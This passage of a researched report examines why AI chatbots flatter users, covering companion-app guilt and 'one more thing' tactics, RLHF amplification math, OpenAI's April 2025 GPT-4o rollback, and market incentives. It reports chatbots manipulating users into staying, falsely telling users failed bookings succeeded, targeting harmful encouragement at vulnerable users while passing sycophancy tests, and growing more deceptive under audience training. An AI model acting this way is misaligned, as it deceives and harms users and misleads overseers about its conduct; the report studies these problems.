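The lack of a penalty is less certain than the gain in engagement. People in the second experiment saw only the hint and never found out whether the chatbot had anything worth saying. The ordinary goodbye also differed between the two experiments. Jessie wished people a calm and peaceful day, while the fictional app replied "Okay. That's all for now", which may have put some people off and made the manipulative messages look better by comparison.

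Curiosity explained much of the effect of the "one more thing" message, and anger led people to send more messages after the other tactics, often to correct the chatbot. Enjoyment did not explain why users stayed longer. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued, and in 75% of them the user said again that they wanted to leave. Many users were being polite. One told the chatbot to take care of itself and said it had "been more than enough".

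In a further experiment with 1,160 people, De Freitas and colleagues found that the hint worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after 15, so it did not depend on an established bond. Real users may be more attached than these participants were. De Freitas had previously found that about half of Replika's users have romantic relationships with their companions, according to the Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). Guilt had no measurable effect on people who had just met Jessie, but it might well affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

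### Heavy use and loneliness

In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people who exchanged more than 300,000 messages with a chatbot over four weeks. The researchers varied whether participants typed or spoke and what kind of conversation they had. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

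People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier, socialised less, depended on it more and were more likely to use it in problematic ways. It is unclear whether heavier use led to these differences or followed from them, because the researchers assigned the type of chatbot at random but let people decide how much to use it. Lonely people may have had more time for it or more need of it. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the study also cannot show how they would have fared without one.

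The first version of the paper reported some differences between voice and text, but a later version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, found no overall effect of the type of chatbot or conversation people were given. People who used the chatbot heavily still tended to fare worse, as did those who trusted it more or felt more drawn to it.

Other evidence on attachment is mixed. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) found that using a companion chatbot for 21 days had no significant effect on people's social health or relationships, although those who saw the chatbot as more human reported a greater effect on their relationships with family and friends. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026), a PsyPost article, describes a year-long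 study of adults in four English-speaking countries. The study suggests that lonely people turned to chatbots for company and that this may have made them lonelier over time.

Whichever way the influence runs, this is a problem for a firm that judges its product by engagement. Heavy users contribute more to any total of messages or minutes, and in the MIT and OpenAI study they were also more dependent. A change that drew in more lonely people, or made existing users more dependent, could look like an improvement. The firm would have to ask users about loneliness separately to see the difference.

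### Users who notice

Some users recognise flattery and resent it. In *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026) collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from Reddit's largest ChatGPT forum from July to December 2025, and grouped how users described, detected and responded to the behaviour. People noticed when ChatGPT praised every question or changed its answer to suit how they asked. Some compared it with other chatbots or tested it with ideas they knew to be bad.

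One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup gave it weak business ideas and found that it supported all of them. The same person wrote about setting up custom instructions to make it challenge their reasoning and switching to Grok, which they praised for telling them that an offensive joke was rude. ChatGPT had convinced another person that a project would succeed. They lost all motivation and gave up the project after realising that the encouragement had been flattery.

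These responses put very different amounts of pressure on a developer. Only users who switch take their business to a competitor. Those who learn to skip the compliments remain customers and give the company little sign that anything is wrong. Those who write custom instructions get a more candid chatbot, but everyone else still gets the flattering one. Others stopped discussing their feelings with AI but still used it for practical tasks, which reduces engagement but may not cost the firm a subscription.

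Many people also liked the validation, and some said it had helped them through trauma or a mental health crisis. Judging by a count of emotional words, about 10% of the discussions expressed positive feelings about sycophancy or similar behaviour and about 9% negative ones. Such counts are rough, and the researchers chose this forum because it contained so many complaints about sycophancy. Noshin and colleagues therefore show how annoyed users respond, but not how common those responses are among ordinary users.

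### Agreement without a taste for it

All of these studies treat agreement as something users like or dislike. In the mathematical model by Cheng and Reshidi described earlier, users can reward agreement even if they only want accurate answers, provided that they check surprising answers more often.

The user judges whether the AI lives up to the advertising from the answer and, if she checks it, from how close it was to the truth. The company chooses in advance how to turn the AI's honest estimates into answers. To keep her as confident as possible, it makes the following loss as small as it can:

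loss = M + D₀ × E[α] + E[α × (r − t)²] / (2v)

The AI's honest estimate is t and its answer is r, both measured as distances from what the user already believes. The user checks the answer with probability α, and E is the average over all answers.

M measures how different the AI's answers look from the bolder answers that an AI of the advertised precision would give. D₀ is the average damage that a check does to an honest answer, which arises because a less precise AI tends to be further from the truth. The last term is the extra damage from distorting the estimate. Its size depends on v, the uncertainty that would remain even with an AI of the advertised precision.

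Suppose a user expects a tax bill of $5,000 and the AI's honest estimate is $6,000. In Cheng and Reshidi's numerical example, the honest weight on the AI's own evidence, rather than on the user's belief, is 0.3, but the advertised precision implies a weight of 0.97. If the user never checks the AI's answers, the company does best by multiplying every departure from her belief by about 1.8, so the AI tells her $6,800. If she checks a quarter of answers, regardless of their content, the AI tells her about $6,190. If she checks every answer, it still tells her about $6,060.

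Now suppose that she hardly ever checks answers close to $5,000, but checks about a quarter of those far from it. The company can then avoid checks by moving an answer towards her belief, which benefits it because checks are so damaging. With these numbers, D₀ is about 9.6 in log odds. A fall of that size would turn even odds that the AI is as good as advertised into odds of less than 1 in 10,000.

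Shifting an answer slightly towards the user's belief reduces the chance of a check roughly in proportion to the size of the shift, but the penalty for distortion grows with the square of the shift, so some shading is worthwhile. Under the best policy in the example, the AI shades about 85% of answers towards the user's belief and exaggerates the rest. It would give her a figure below $6,000, unless $1,000 were an unusually large departure from her belief for this AI.

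This model uses no data on users, and it is unclear how much more often people check surprising answers. Some of the Reddit users did the opposite and tested ChatGPT because it kept agreeing with them. Researchers could test the model's predictions. Shading should disappear on topics where the AI is nearly as precise as advertised and become more common as the company advertises higher precision, provided that surprise affects checking. Removing users' approval from training would not remove the incentive to shade.

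### Ratings, intentions and retention

People can rate a reply highly without planning to return, and they can plan to return but not do it. The studies differ in which of these outcomes they measured.

| Study | Immediate reaction | Intention or choice | Actual use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quality and trust | Would return with similar questions | Not measured |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Usefulness and enjoyment | Chose the same or a different chatbot for a later task | Not measured after the experiment |
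| De Freitas and colleagues | Anger, curiosity, guilt and enjoyment | Would stop using a fictional app | Up to ten minutes after saying goodbye |
| Fang and colleagues | Not the focus | Not the focus | Amount of use over four weeks |
| Noshin and colleagues | Feelings expressed on Reddit | Accounts of switching or withdrawing | Not measured |

None of these studies measured whether people given a more flattering chatbot are more likely to still be using it months later, which is the kind of retention that matters to a company. Fang and colleagues came closest by tracking use over several weeks, but they did not vary how much the chatbot flattered people.

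Ratings and intentions may also be poor guides to retention. Jessie's users stayed longer without enjoying it more, so a survey about enjoyment would have missed the effect. Some Reddit users complained about ChatGPT and then wrote instructions to make it usable for them, so counting complaints would overstate the number of customers lost. A better test would randomly assign people a flattering or candid version and count how many remained after six months. Researchers outside the large AI companies would find that difficult, but the companies already run shorter A/B tests of this kind when choosing which model to release.

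## How does a reply that users like become a habit of the next model?

Developers use approval from users to choose among replies during training, and again to choose among finished versions before release. A developer can therefore guard against flattery in training and still choose a flattering version for release.

### From ratings to rewards

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or existing models. The developer then collects judgements of the model's own replies. Paid workers or ordinary users compare two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one, or users click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single reply.

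People can't judge every reply in a training run, so the developer trains a second model, called a reward model or preference model, to predict their judgements. For paired comparisons, the usual method gives each reply a score and assumes that raters' choices depend on the difference between the scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(score of A − score of B)))

In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers one reply to another depends on the difference between their scores. If the scores are equal, each reply has a 50% chance of being preferred. A reply that scores 0.5 higher than the other has a 62% chance. The developer adjusts the reward model until its scores fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. If users rate single replies with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, the reward model can instead estimate the probability that a reply gets a thumbs-up.

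The developer then trains the chatbot on the reward model's scores, a stage called reinforcement learning. Selection acts on replies at this stage. The same model answers everybody, so rewarding it for praising one person's poem can also make it more likely to praise other people's.

### How much the weights matter

A chatbot that maximised its score without restraint could drift into strange text that happens to score well. Developers therefore usually add a penalty for moving away from the model as it was before this stage. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from a standard result about the best possible compromise between the reward and this penalty:

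new probability of a reply ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". The formula uses it instead of an equals sign because the probabilities of all possible replies must add up to 100%. The larger β is, the closer the chatbot stays to its starting point and the less the reward changes its replies. Shapira and colleagues use β for the inverse of this quantity. Real training only approximates the formula.

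In an example with invented numbers, a chatbot shown a business plan gives a flattering reply 20% of the time and a plain one 80% of the time. The flattering reply scores 0.5 higher than the plain one on predicted user ratings, but 0.4 lower with an honesty grader, another model that scores replies for candour. The developer uses a weighted sum of the two scores and sets β to 0.1.

| Weight on user ratings | Weight on honesty grader | Combined reward for flattery | Flattering replies after training |
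|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | −0.22 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 0.8 | −0.02 | 17% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.06 | 12% |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | +0.14 | 50% |

In the first row, the combined reward is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = −0.22. Since exp(−2.2) is about 0.11, the ratio of flattering to plain replies falls from 20:80 to about 2.2:80, or 3%. In the last row, exp(1.4) is about 4.06, and the ratio rises to about 81:80.

In the two middle rows, where only one weight changes, the chatbot still flatters less than it did before training. A developer who tested each change separately would find nothing alarming, but together the changes raise flattery from 3% to 50%.

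Training can also turn raters' mild preference for flattery into something the chatbot does almost every time. A lead of 0.5 means only 62% of raters prefer the flattering reply. If their ratings were the only reward, with a weight of 1, the chatbot would flatter 97% of the time.

Shapira and colleagues prove that the change in a chatbot's sycophancy equals the covariance between agreement and exp(reward / β), divided by the average of exp(reward / β). This is the within-group part of the Price equation, with exp(reward / β) in place of the number of offspring. In the last row of the table, flattering replies have an advantage of about 4 to 1. Here, a combined reward of only 0.018 would give them the 1.2 to 1 advantage that the flattering variants had in the earlier example with two firms.

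The researchers also work out the smallest correction that stops sycophancy from rising, which is to subtract a fixed amount from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the last row, an equivalent penalty for flattery would be 0.14, which removes its whole advantage. This is policing in the biological sense. It depends on detecting agreement reliably, though, and a chatbot trained this way may learn forms of agreement that the detector misses.

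### What raters reward

Whether flattery has a positive reward in practice depends on the raters. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, using the AI assistants of 2023. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's data on which replies people found more helpful. GPT-4 compared each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user. They then estimated how much each feature affected the raters' choices when the others stayed the same.

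Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. The effect was small, since no feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies. But training can amplify a small preference. With β = 0.1 and no other reward, a 56% preference would raise a reply's share from 20% to about 74%.

Sharma and colleagues also tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2, using 266 common misconceptions. The model scored a persuasive reply that confirmed the misconception above a correction with no explanation 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic reply still scored higher 45% of the time. Human raters also preferred the explained corrections, but less reliably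 as the misconceptions got harder.

Some forms of sycophancy, including biased feedback on users' work, increased as reinforcement learning trained Claude 2 towards this preference model. When the researchers instead took up to 32 replies from an earlier model and kept the one the preference model scored highest, the chosen replies repeated users' mistakes less often.

Shapira and colleagues found a similar mixture in publicly available reward models. For each prompt containing a false belief, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others.

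They suspect, but did not test, that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the reply, because that person is more likely to share the misconception. If they are right, replacing paid raters with users' clicks would select more strongly for agreement, even if neither group likes flattery for its own sake.

### Flattery that was already there

Sharma and colleagues noticed that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, followed this up by testing three families of small open models, OLMo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, whose developers had published a copy of the model from each stage of training. Three tests measured whether each copy abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions, or validated users who asked for advice.

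Most of the sycophancy was in place before preference training. On the advice test, for example, OLMo 3 scored 52.9% after learning from text, 83.9% after supervised fine-tuning and 87.9% after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and the datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy were all fine-tuning datasets.

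In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 model versions from five families. They found that dropping an answer when the user objects was largely absent before post-training and present in every model afterwards. Yang and colleagues, however, found that models without post-training gave up correct answers in 59% to 78% of cases. Such models are hard to test because they have not learned to hold a conversation, and the team had to discard outputs in which the models made up their own questions.

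These results weaken the claim that users' preferences create sycophancy, but they are compatible with the formula, which only multiplies a tendency the model already has. In the invented case, a chatbot trained without user ratings or an honesty grader would still flatter 20% of the time. To lower that rate, the developer would have to penalise flattery or choose better examples for fine-tuning.

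Preferences can also affect fine-tuning, because larger commercial models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the fine-tuning examples. A habit that users rewarded at one company could therefore reach another company's model through these examples. Yang and colleagues could not trace this because the commercial developers do not publish how they train their models. Three small models trained on public data also cannot show what happens when a company continually trains on ratings from its own users.

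### Training on hearts

Meta has trained a reward model to predict which messages from its chatbot, Meta AI, will receive a heart, or "Love" reaction, from users (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*). Users give hearts to about one message in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to be using Meta AI the following week, although this correlation does not show that earning more hearts would make people stay.

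The researchers trained three versions of a chatbot, with the same weights on helpfulness and safety but different weights on hearts. They then compared the versions in an A/B test with at least a million prompts each.

| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts from users | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

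The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also began saying goodbye before users had finished, with phrases such as "sending love", because people tend to send a heart at the end of a conversation. The companion apps described earlier instead tried to stop people leaving. Training on approval can therefore reduce engagement, depending on which clicks the developer counts.

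The reward model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones but very good at predicting hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score correlated at 0.95 with the change in hearts once users had the new version. Han and colleagues suggest using the score to block any release that would please users less, alongside checks for accuracy, helpfulness and safety. Without those other checks, the same preference would select both the replies during training and the version to release, so a flattering model would pass both times.

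### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had been doing something close to this for some time by training GPT-4o on users' preferences. *As Google Gains In AI, OpenAI Is Racing To Fend It Off* (Low, 2025), a repost of a *Wall Street Journal* report by Sam Schechner and colleagues, describes the method. ChatGPT showed users two responses side by side millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on a distillation of their choices. Staff called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO.

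Prerelease versions that relied heavily on such signals hardly improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but did far better than expected on LM Arena, a public website where visitors compare models without knowing which is which. One person who worked on the model described the resulting rise in daily users as a "wow" bump. Some staff had warned that overusing these signals could make the model unsafe.

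In the *New York Times* article *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) describe how OpenAI developed the April update, drawing on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Engineers made many candidate versions of GPT-4o using slightly different training recipes. OpenAI then ran an A/B test with some of its users on the handful that scored highest for intelligence and safety. A version that staff called HH clearly won. Users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back every day, according to four employees.

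This is rare evidence of what people did after using a more flattering chatbot, rather than what they said they would do. It cannot isolate the effect of flattery, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent information.

HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, for what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". A team member told the reporters that HH had felt off, that it did too much to prolong conversations, and that it validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem. OpenAI's account is milder: some testers felt the model was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing.

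In its published guidelines, OpenAI had already told the model to avoid sycophancy, but none of its release checks tested for it. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022. The safety tests that could block an OpenAI release dealt mostly with malicious users. Without a sycophancy test, OpenAI had to weigh its testers' impressions against good scores and a successful A/B test, and it decided to launch.

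The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". Users complained almost immediately that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. When one user jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", it replied that the idea "has potential". OpenAI later acknowledged more serious problems than flattery, such as fuelling users' anger and urging them to act impulsively.

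Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring GG, the version from late March, which Altman also considered too sycophantic. The rollback took about a day.

In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. In a longer account a few days later, it wrote that the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Together with the other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately. The invented case above has the same pattern, though OpenAI did not disclose its actual weights.

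Public embarrassment led OpenAI to withdraw HH within days, much faster than a lawsuit or a lost contract could have. But by then the version had already reached ChatGPT's users, about 500 million people a week at the time, and its behaviour was easy to recognise and share. In the A/B test, each user had indicated which response they liked. After the release, people could also see what ChatGPT was telling everyone else, which may be why the update did well in the test and badly in public.

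OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when A/B results are good, which is a form of policing.

### Pleasing only the users who want it

HH flattered almost everyone, which made its flattery easy to detect. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier experiment that produced a chatbot that behaved badly with very few users. The researchers repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. The conversations covered personal problems, ticket bookings, risky decisions and politics.

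The model had undergone safety training and at first behaved well in most cases, but harmful habits appeared within a few rounds. It encouraged drug use when the user wanted encouragement. When a booking failed, it told the user the booking had succeeded, because users gave error messages bad ratings and couldn't see what had happened.

The researchers then changed the conversations about personal problems so that only 2% of users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement and everyone else appropriate advice. It could identify them from a short description of them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and other cues also worked. Its scores on standard sycophancy tests did not change noticeably. A company that looked only at average ratings and test results would therefore see satisfied users and no sign of the problem.

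Attempts to prevent harmful behaviour had mixed results. When the researchers used another model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to travel in such bad weather. Filtering out only the obvious forms of cheating can favour the less obvious ones. Adding ordinary safety examples improved the model's test scores but hardly reduced the harmful encouragement, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data.

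All the users were simulated, and Williams and colleagues admit that some of the feedback is unrealistic. They argue that it needs to be realistic only for a small minority of users, since the model can learn to target them. The experiment is therefore a good reason to look for targeted behaviour in commercial chatbots, but it does not show how common such behaviour is.

### Competing for an audience

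*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) studied models trying to win over an audience rather than please one user. Models wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for congressional candidates and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two competing messages. GPT-4o-mini simulated 20 people with different biographies, who each explained what they thought of the messages and chose one.

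The researchers then trained the model on the messages that most of the audience preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the audience's reasons. They used two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, and instructed both to remain truthful.

The trained models' messages beat those from the original models between 50.1% and 57.5% of the time. GPT-4o then checked all the messages for five kinds of problem, such as false claims about a product or populist rhetoric. Problems became more common in nine of the ten combinations of model and problem. The table gives the share of messages with false or misleading content.

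| Model and type of message | Before training | Trained on winning messages | Trained on winners and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, sales pitches | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Llama, sales pitches | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Qwen, campaign statements | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
| Llama, campaign statements | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Qwen, social media posts | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Llama, social media posts | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

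The abstract that El and Zou presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026 gives more dramatic figures because it reports relative changes. The "188.6%" increase in disinformation on social media is Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% of posts. The abstract also pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these numbers come from different training methods, and the method with the 6.3% gain increased deception by 5.7%. The election figures combine results from two models. These pairs are therefore better evidence that deception rises with success than of how much it rises for a given gain.

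The results also depend on who is in the simulated audience. El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by details such as age, education and income. The trained models again won more often. On average, misleading sales pitches and populist rhetoric again increased, disinformation in campaign statements did not change, and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

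In one test, real people compared product descriptions that Llama wrote before and after training. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), close to the result with the simulated audience, so the training made the descriptions more persuasive to humans too. It is less clear that people would reward the false claims, since El and Zou point out that real customers can use outside knowledge to catch and punish them. Nobody in the experiment received the product, sent it back or warned other buyers. The experiment included selection among messages but no firm that could lose business, so it cannot show whether repeat customers would stop the "race to the bottom" that El and Zou fear.

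## Do customers and revenue punish a firm whose model flatters?

Repeat customers can deter a firm from offering poor quality only if they notice it and the firm then loses more than it gained from it. Surveys and purchasing data up to late 2026 suggest that organisations choose AI models mainly for capability, price and data security. There is little sign that many have dropped a developer because its models flatter.

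### What a reputation is worth

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler explained why buyers must pay a premium, a price above cost, for good quality that they cannot check in advance. A firm that secretly sells something worse than it promised saves money at once and loses customers when they find out. Losing them would not hurt a firm that was selling at cost, but a firm that charges a premium would forfeit it. Carl Shapiro added in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (1983) that a new firm must first sell good products at a loss until people trust it, and that the later premium is the return on that investment.

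A firm keeps its quality up when:

chance of detection × value of the future premium > gain from cutting quality

Suppose the premium brings in 10 a year indefinitely, starting next year, and the firm discounts future income at 10% a year. The premium is then worth 10 / 0.10 = 100 today. If cutting quality would bring in 30 immediately, the threat of losing the premium deters the firm only if detection is at least 30% likely. The table shows how changing one assumption at a time moves that threshold.

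| Change to the example | Value of the premium at risk | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 30% |
| Customers take three years longer to leave | 75 | 40% |
| The firm discounts future income at 30% a year | 33 | 90% |
| Only a fifth of customers leave | 20 | No chance is high enough |

A developer that urgently needs money for its next model is in a similar position to the firm with the 30% discount rate. The last row matters for AI because many organisations, according to the purchasing data, pay several developers at once and can add another without dropping the ones they already use.

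### Who notices flattery

In Klein and Leffler's model, buyers learn a product's quality by using it, but someone who receives a false but welcome answer may never learn that it was false. If a chatbot tells a man that he was right to stop speaking to his brother, he will not see how a more candid answer would have turned out. Economists call products whose quality is hard to judge even after use credence goods, and the usual examples are car repairs and medical treatment. Users also see only their own conversations, so they cannot tell whether the chatbot would have taken the brother's side if the brother had asked. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people often failed to notice the flattery and called the AI that endorsed them "objective".

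Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), written by four former US federal technologists, reports AI experts' warning that the April 2025 update to GPT-4o was an obvious case of sycophancy and that more skilful sycophancy would be harder to spot. The brief also notes that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for anyone to verify them. Three months after the rollback, customers therefore could not independently check whether the company had kept its promises.

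An organisation can test for flattery by asking a model the same question many times, attaching a different opinion each time, and seeing whether the answer changes. It can also compare the answers with ones it knows to be right. Marshall's *Swapping AI models is easier said than done* (2026), based on interviews for VentureBeat, reports that companies already run tests before they change models. The software company Box tests models together with the code around them. Customers of Tetrate, a start-up whose software picks a model for each request, try the software with one team and extend it to others only if the answers are as good as before and costs have fallen. Marshall does not describe anyone testing for flattery, though a test of accuracy would catch some false agreement.

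Much of this checking concerns work in which flattery is probably rare. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that could be assigned to a department in October 2026, according to *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026), which uses data on purchases made through the expense-management company Ramp. Engineers can run tests to see whether a program works. As described earlier, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave excessive praise far more often in moral reasoning than in chemistry. If code is more like chemistry in this respect, the most careful customers are checking the work in which flattery is least common. They could still miss a model that praises a badly designed program because it runs.

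### What organisations say they want

The investment firm Menlo Ventures has asked companies why they change models. In its 2024 survey, quoted by Willison (2024), the most common reasons were security and safety (46%), price (44%), performance (42%) and expanded capabilities (41%). In summer 2025, Menlo Ventures (2025) surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at start-ups and large companies. Of these, 61% named performance, 36% price and 22% security and compliance, according to heise's *Changing of the guard*. The wording of the security category changed between the surveys, so the fall from 46% to 22% may not mean that buyers worried less about security.

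Neither honesty nor sycophancy is among these reasons. Buyers may still care about false agreement. Someone who dropped a model for agreeing with a mistaken analyst could have called the problem "performance", since that term covers reliability as well as speed and coding skill. Flattery that leaves the answer correct would not obviously count as a performance problem.

"Trust" is equally broad. Wang, Kahl and Xu (2026), in *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race*, surveyed 100 senior executives at very large companies for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Just over half (54%) said that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, had sped up their adoption of AI. One reason they gave was that the models' accuracy and explainability increased their trust. This is the closest any of the surveys comes to showing that customers reward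 candour. Elsewhere in the survey, trust means something different. For example, the share of executives comfortable buying models directly from the developer rose from about 40% to about 80% in two years, and some preferred proprietary models for their data security.

Later evidence also concerns customers' control over their data and systems more than the candour of models. In a December 2026 survey by EY (2026), the accounting and consulting firm, senior leaders in the United States were willing to accept higher costs and slower rollouts to protect their data, govern autonomous systems and depend less on a single supplier. PYMNTS's *The Best Enterprise AI System Is One CFOs Are Allowed to Use* (2026) argues that a provider's terms for retaining customers' data can matter more than its benchmark scores. These buyers will pay for trustworthiness, as reputation theory requires, but a developer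 can protect a client's data and still sell a model that flatters the client's staff.

Business users know about the problem. Allison, in *How can enterprise AI be made less sycophantic?*, a feature for Computer Weekly, treats sycophancy as a drag on efficiency. But changing supplier to avoid it takes a lot of work. In the 2025 Menlo survey, only 11% had switched vendors in the past year, while 66% had upgraded to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had changed nothing. In October 2026, VentureBeat surveyed people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Marshall reports that 47% of their companies had replaced the model inside a working product in the past year, whether or not they changed vendor. Of those companies, 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering, and 45% either had to rework the product because performance fell or went back to the old model.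 VentureBeat did not ask why they had replaced the model. A company would have to object strongly to flattery to accept weeks of work to remove it, especially when it could add a line to the model's instructions instead.

### Anthropic's gains

Anthropic is the most obvious example of a developer that business customers may have rewarded for candour. It was testing for sycophancy as early as 2022, and it has become the market leader. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic passed OpenAI in April 2026 among businesses that use Ramp, with 34.4% paying for its products and 32.3% paying for OpenAI's. By October the figures were 44.8% and 40.6%. Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026) puts Anthropic's share of company spending on direct access to models at 55%, up from 40% a year earlier, and OpenAI's at 31%, up from 27%. Menlo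 has invested in Anthropic and Andreessen Horowitz in OpenAI, but both say Anthropic is gaining.

Menlo's 2025 report and Wang and colleagues also agree about the cause of Anthropic's rise, and neither mentions flattery. Menlo credits it mostly to code generation, where Claude had 42% of the market and OpenAI 21%. Wang and colleagues found that executives cited rapid improvements in capability, particularly in software development and data analysis.

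The timing also counts against candour as the main cause. The April 2025 update made OpenAI the best-known example of a flattering developer, so if customers punished flattery, they should have turned against OpenAI afterwards. But in Menlo's surveys, its share had already fallen from 50% in 2023 to 34% in 2024, months before the update, and was 25% in mid-2025. The scandal may have contributed to the later part of the fall. According to The Decoder, OpenAI's share of businesses on Ramp was slightly higher in April 2026 than a year earlier, while Anthropic's had quadrupled.

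Most of Anthropic's growth on Ramp therefore did not come from companies leaving OpenAI. In Kharazian's figures for October 2026, only 56.8% of businesses paid for any AI, yet the shares paying Anthropic and OpenAI add up to 85.4%, so at least 28.6% must have been paying both. Kharazian's *Anthropic's breakout month* put the overlap at 16% in early 2026, double the figure of a year before. The index counts how many firms pay each developer, not how much they spend, so a company that moved most of its work from OpenAI to Anthropic but kept a few ChatGPT accounts would still count as a customer of both.

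Demand for code may still make models more candid indirectly. According to Menlo's 2025 report, developers had begun to improve coding models by rewarding results that a computer can check, such as whether a program works. The more a developer relies on such rewards, the less its training depends on approval. But the effect would be strongest on questions with checkable answers and weaker in conversations about relationships, where Claude was more often sycophantic. Few corporate buyers will ever test those conversations.

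### Cheap Chinese models

If companies chose developers for their reputations, cheap models from less familiar firms should get little use. Estimates of their use vary. In July 2026, The Daily Upside's *OpenAI Doubles Agentic User Base as Cheaper Chinese Models Threaten US Dominance* reported that models from Chinese developers such as Moonshot, Alibaba and DeepSeek processed roughly half of the text that American companies handle with AI. Menlo's 2026 report attributes 19% of usage and 4% of spending to open-source models from all countries. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* found that only 6.4% of businesses that pay for AI used the routing services through which companies often reach open models.

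These sources measure different things. A few heavy users can process a lot of text without changing the number of firms that use a model, and a model's low price keeps its share of spending small. Ramp's data would also miss companies that download a model and run it on their own machines. The figures of half and 19% are still hard to reconcile, and Menlo explains its measurements in much more detail.

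The spread of these models shows that some companies will give up a familiar supplier for a lower price, but not that they accept more flattery. None of these sources compares how much the Chinese and American models flatter, and a buyer may have tested a cheap model and found it candid. Buyers can also retrain a model they have downloaded, and if they remove its flattery themselves, the developer loses nothing by having put it there.

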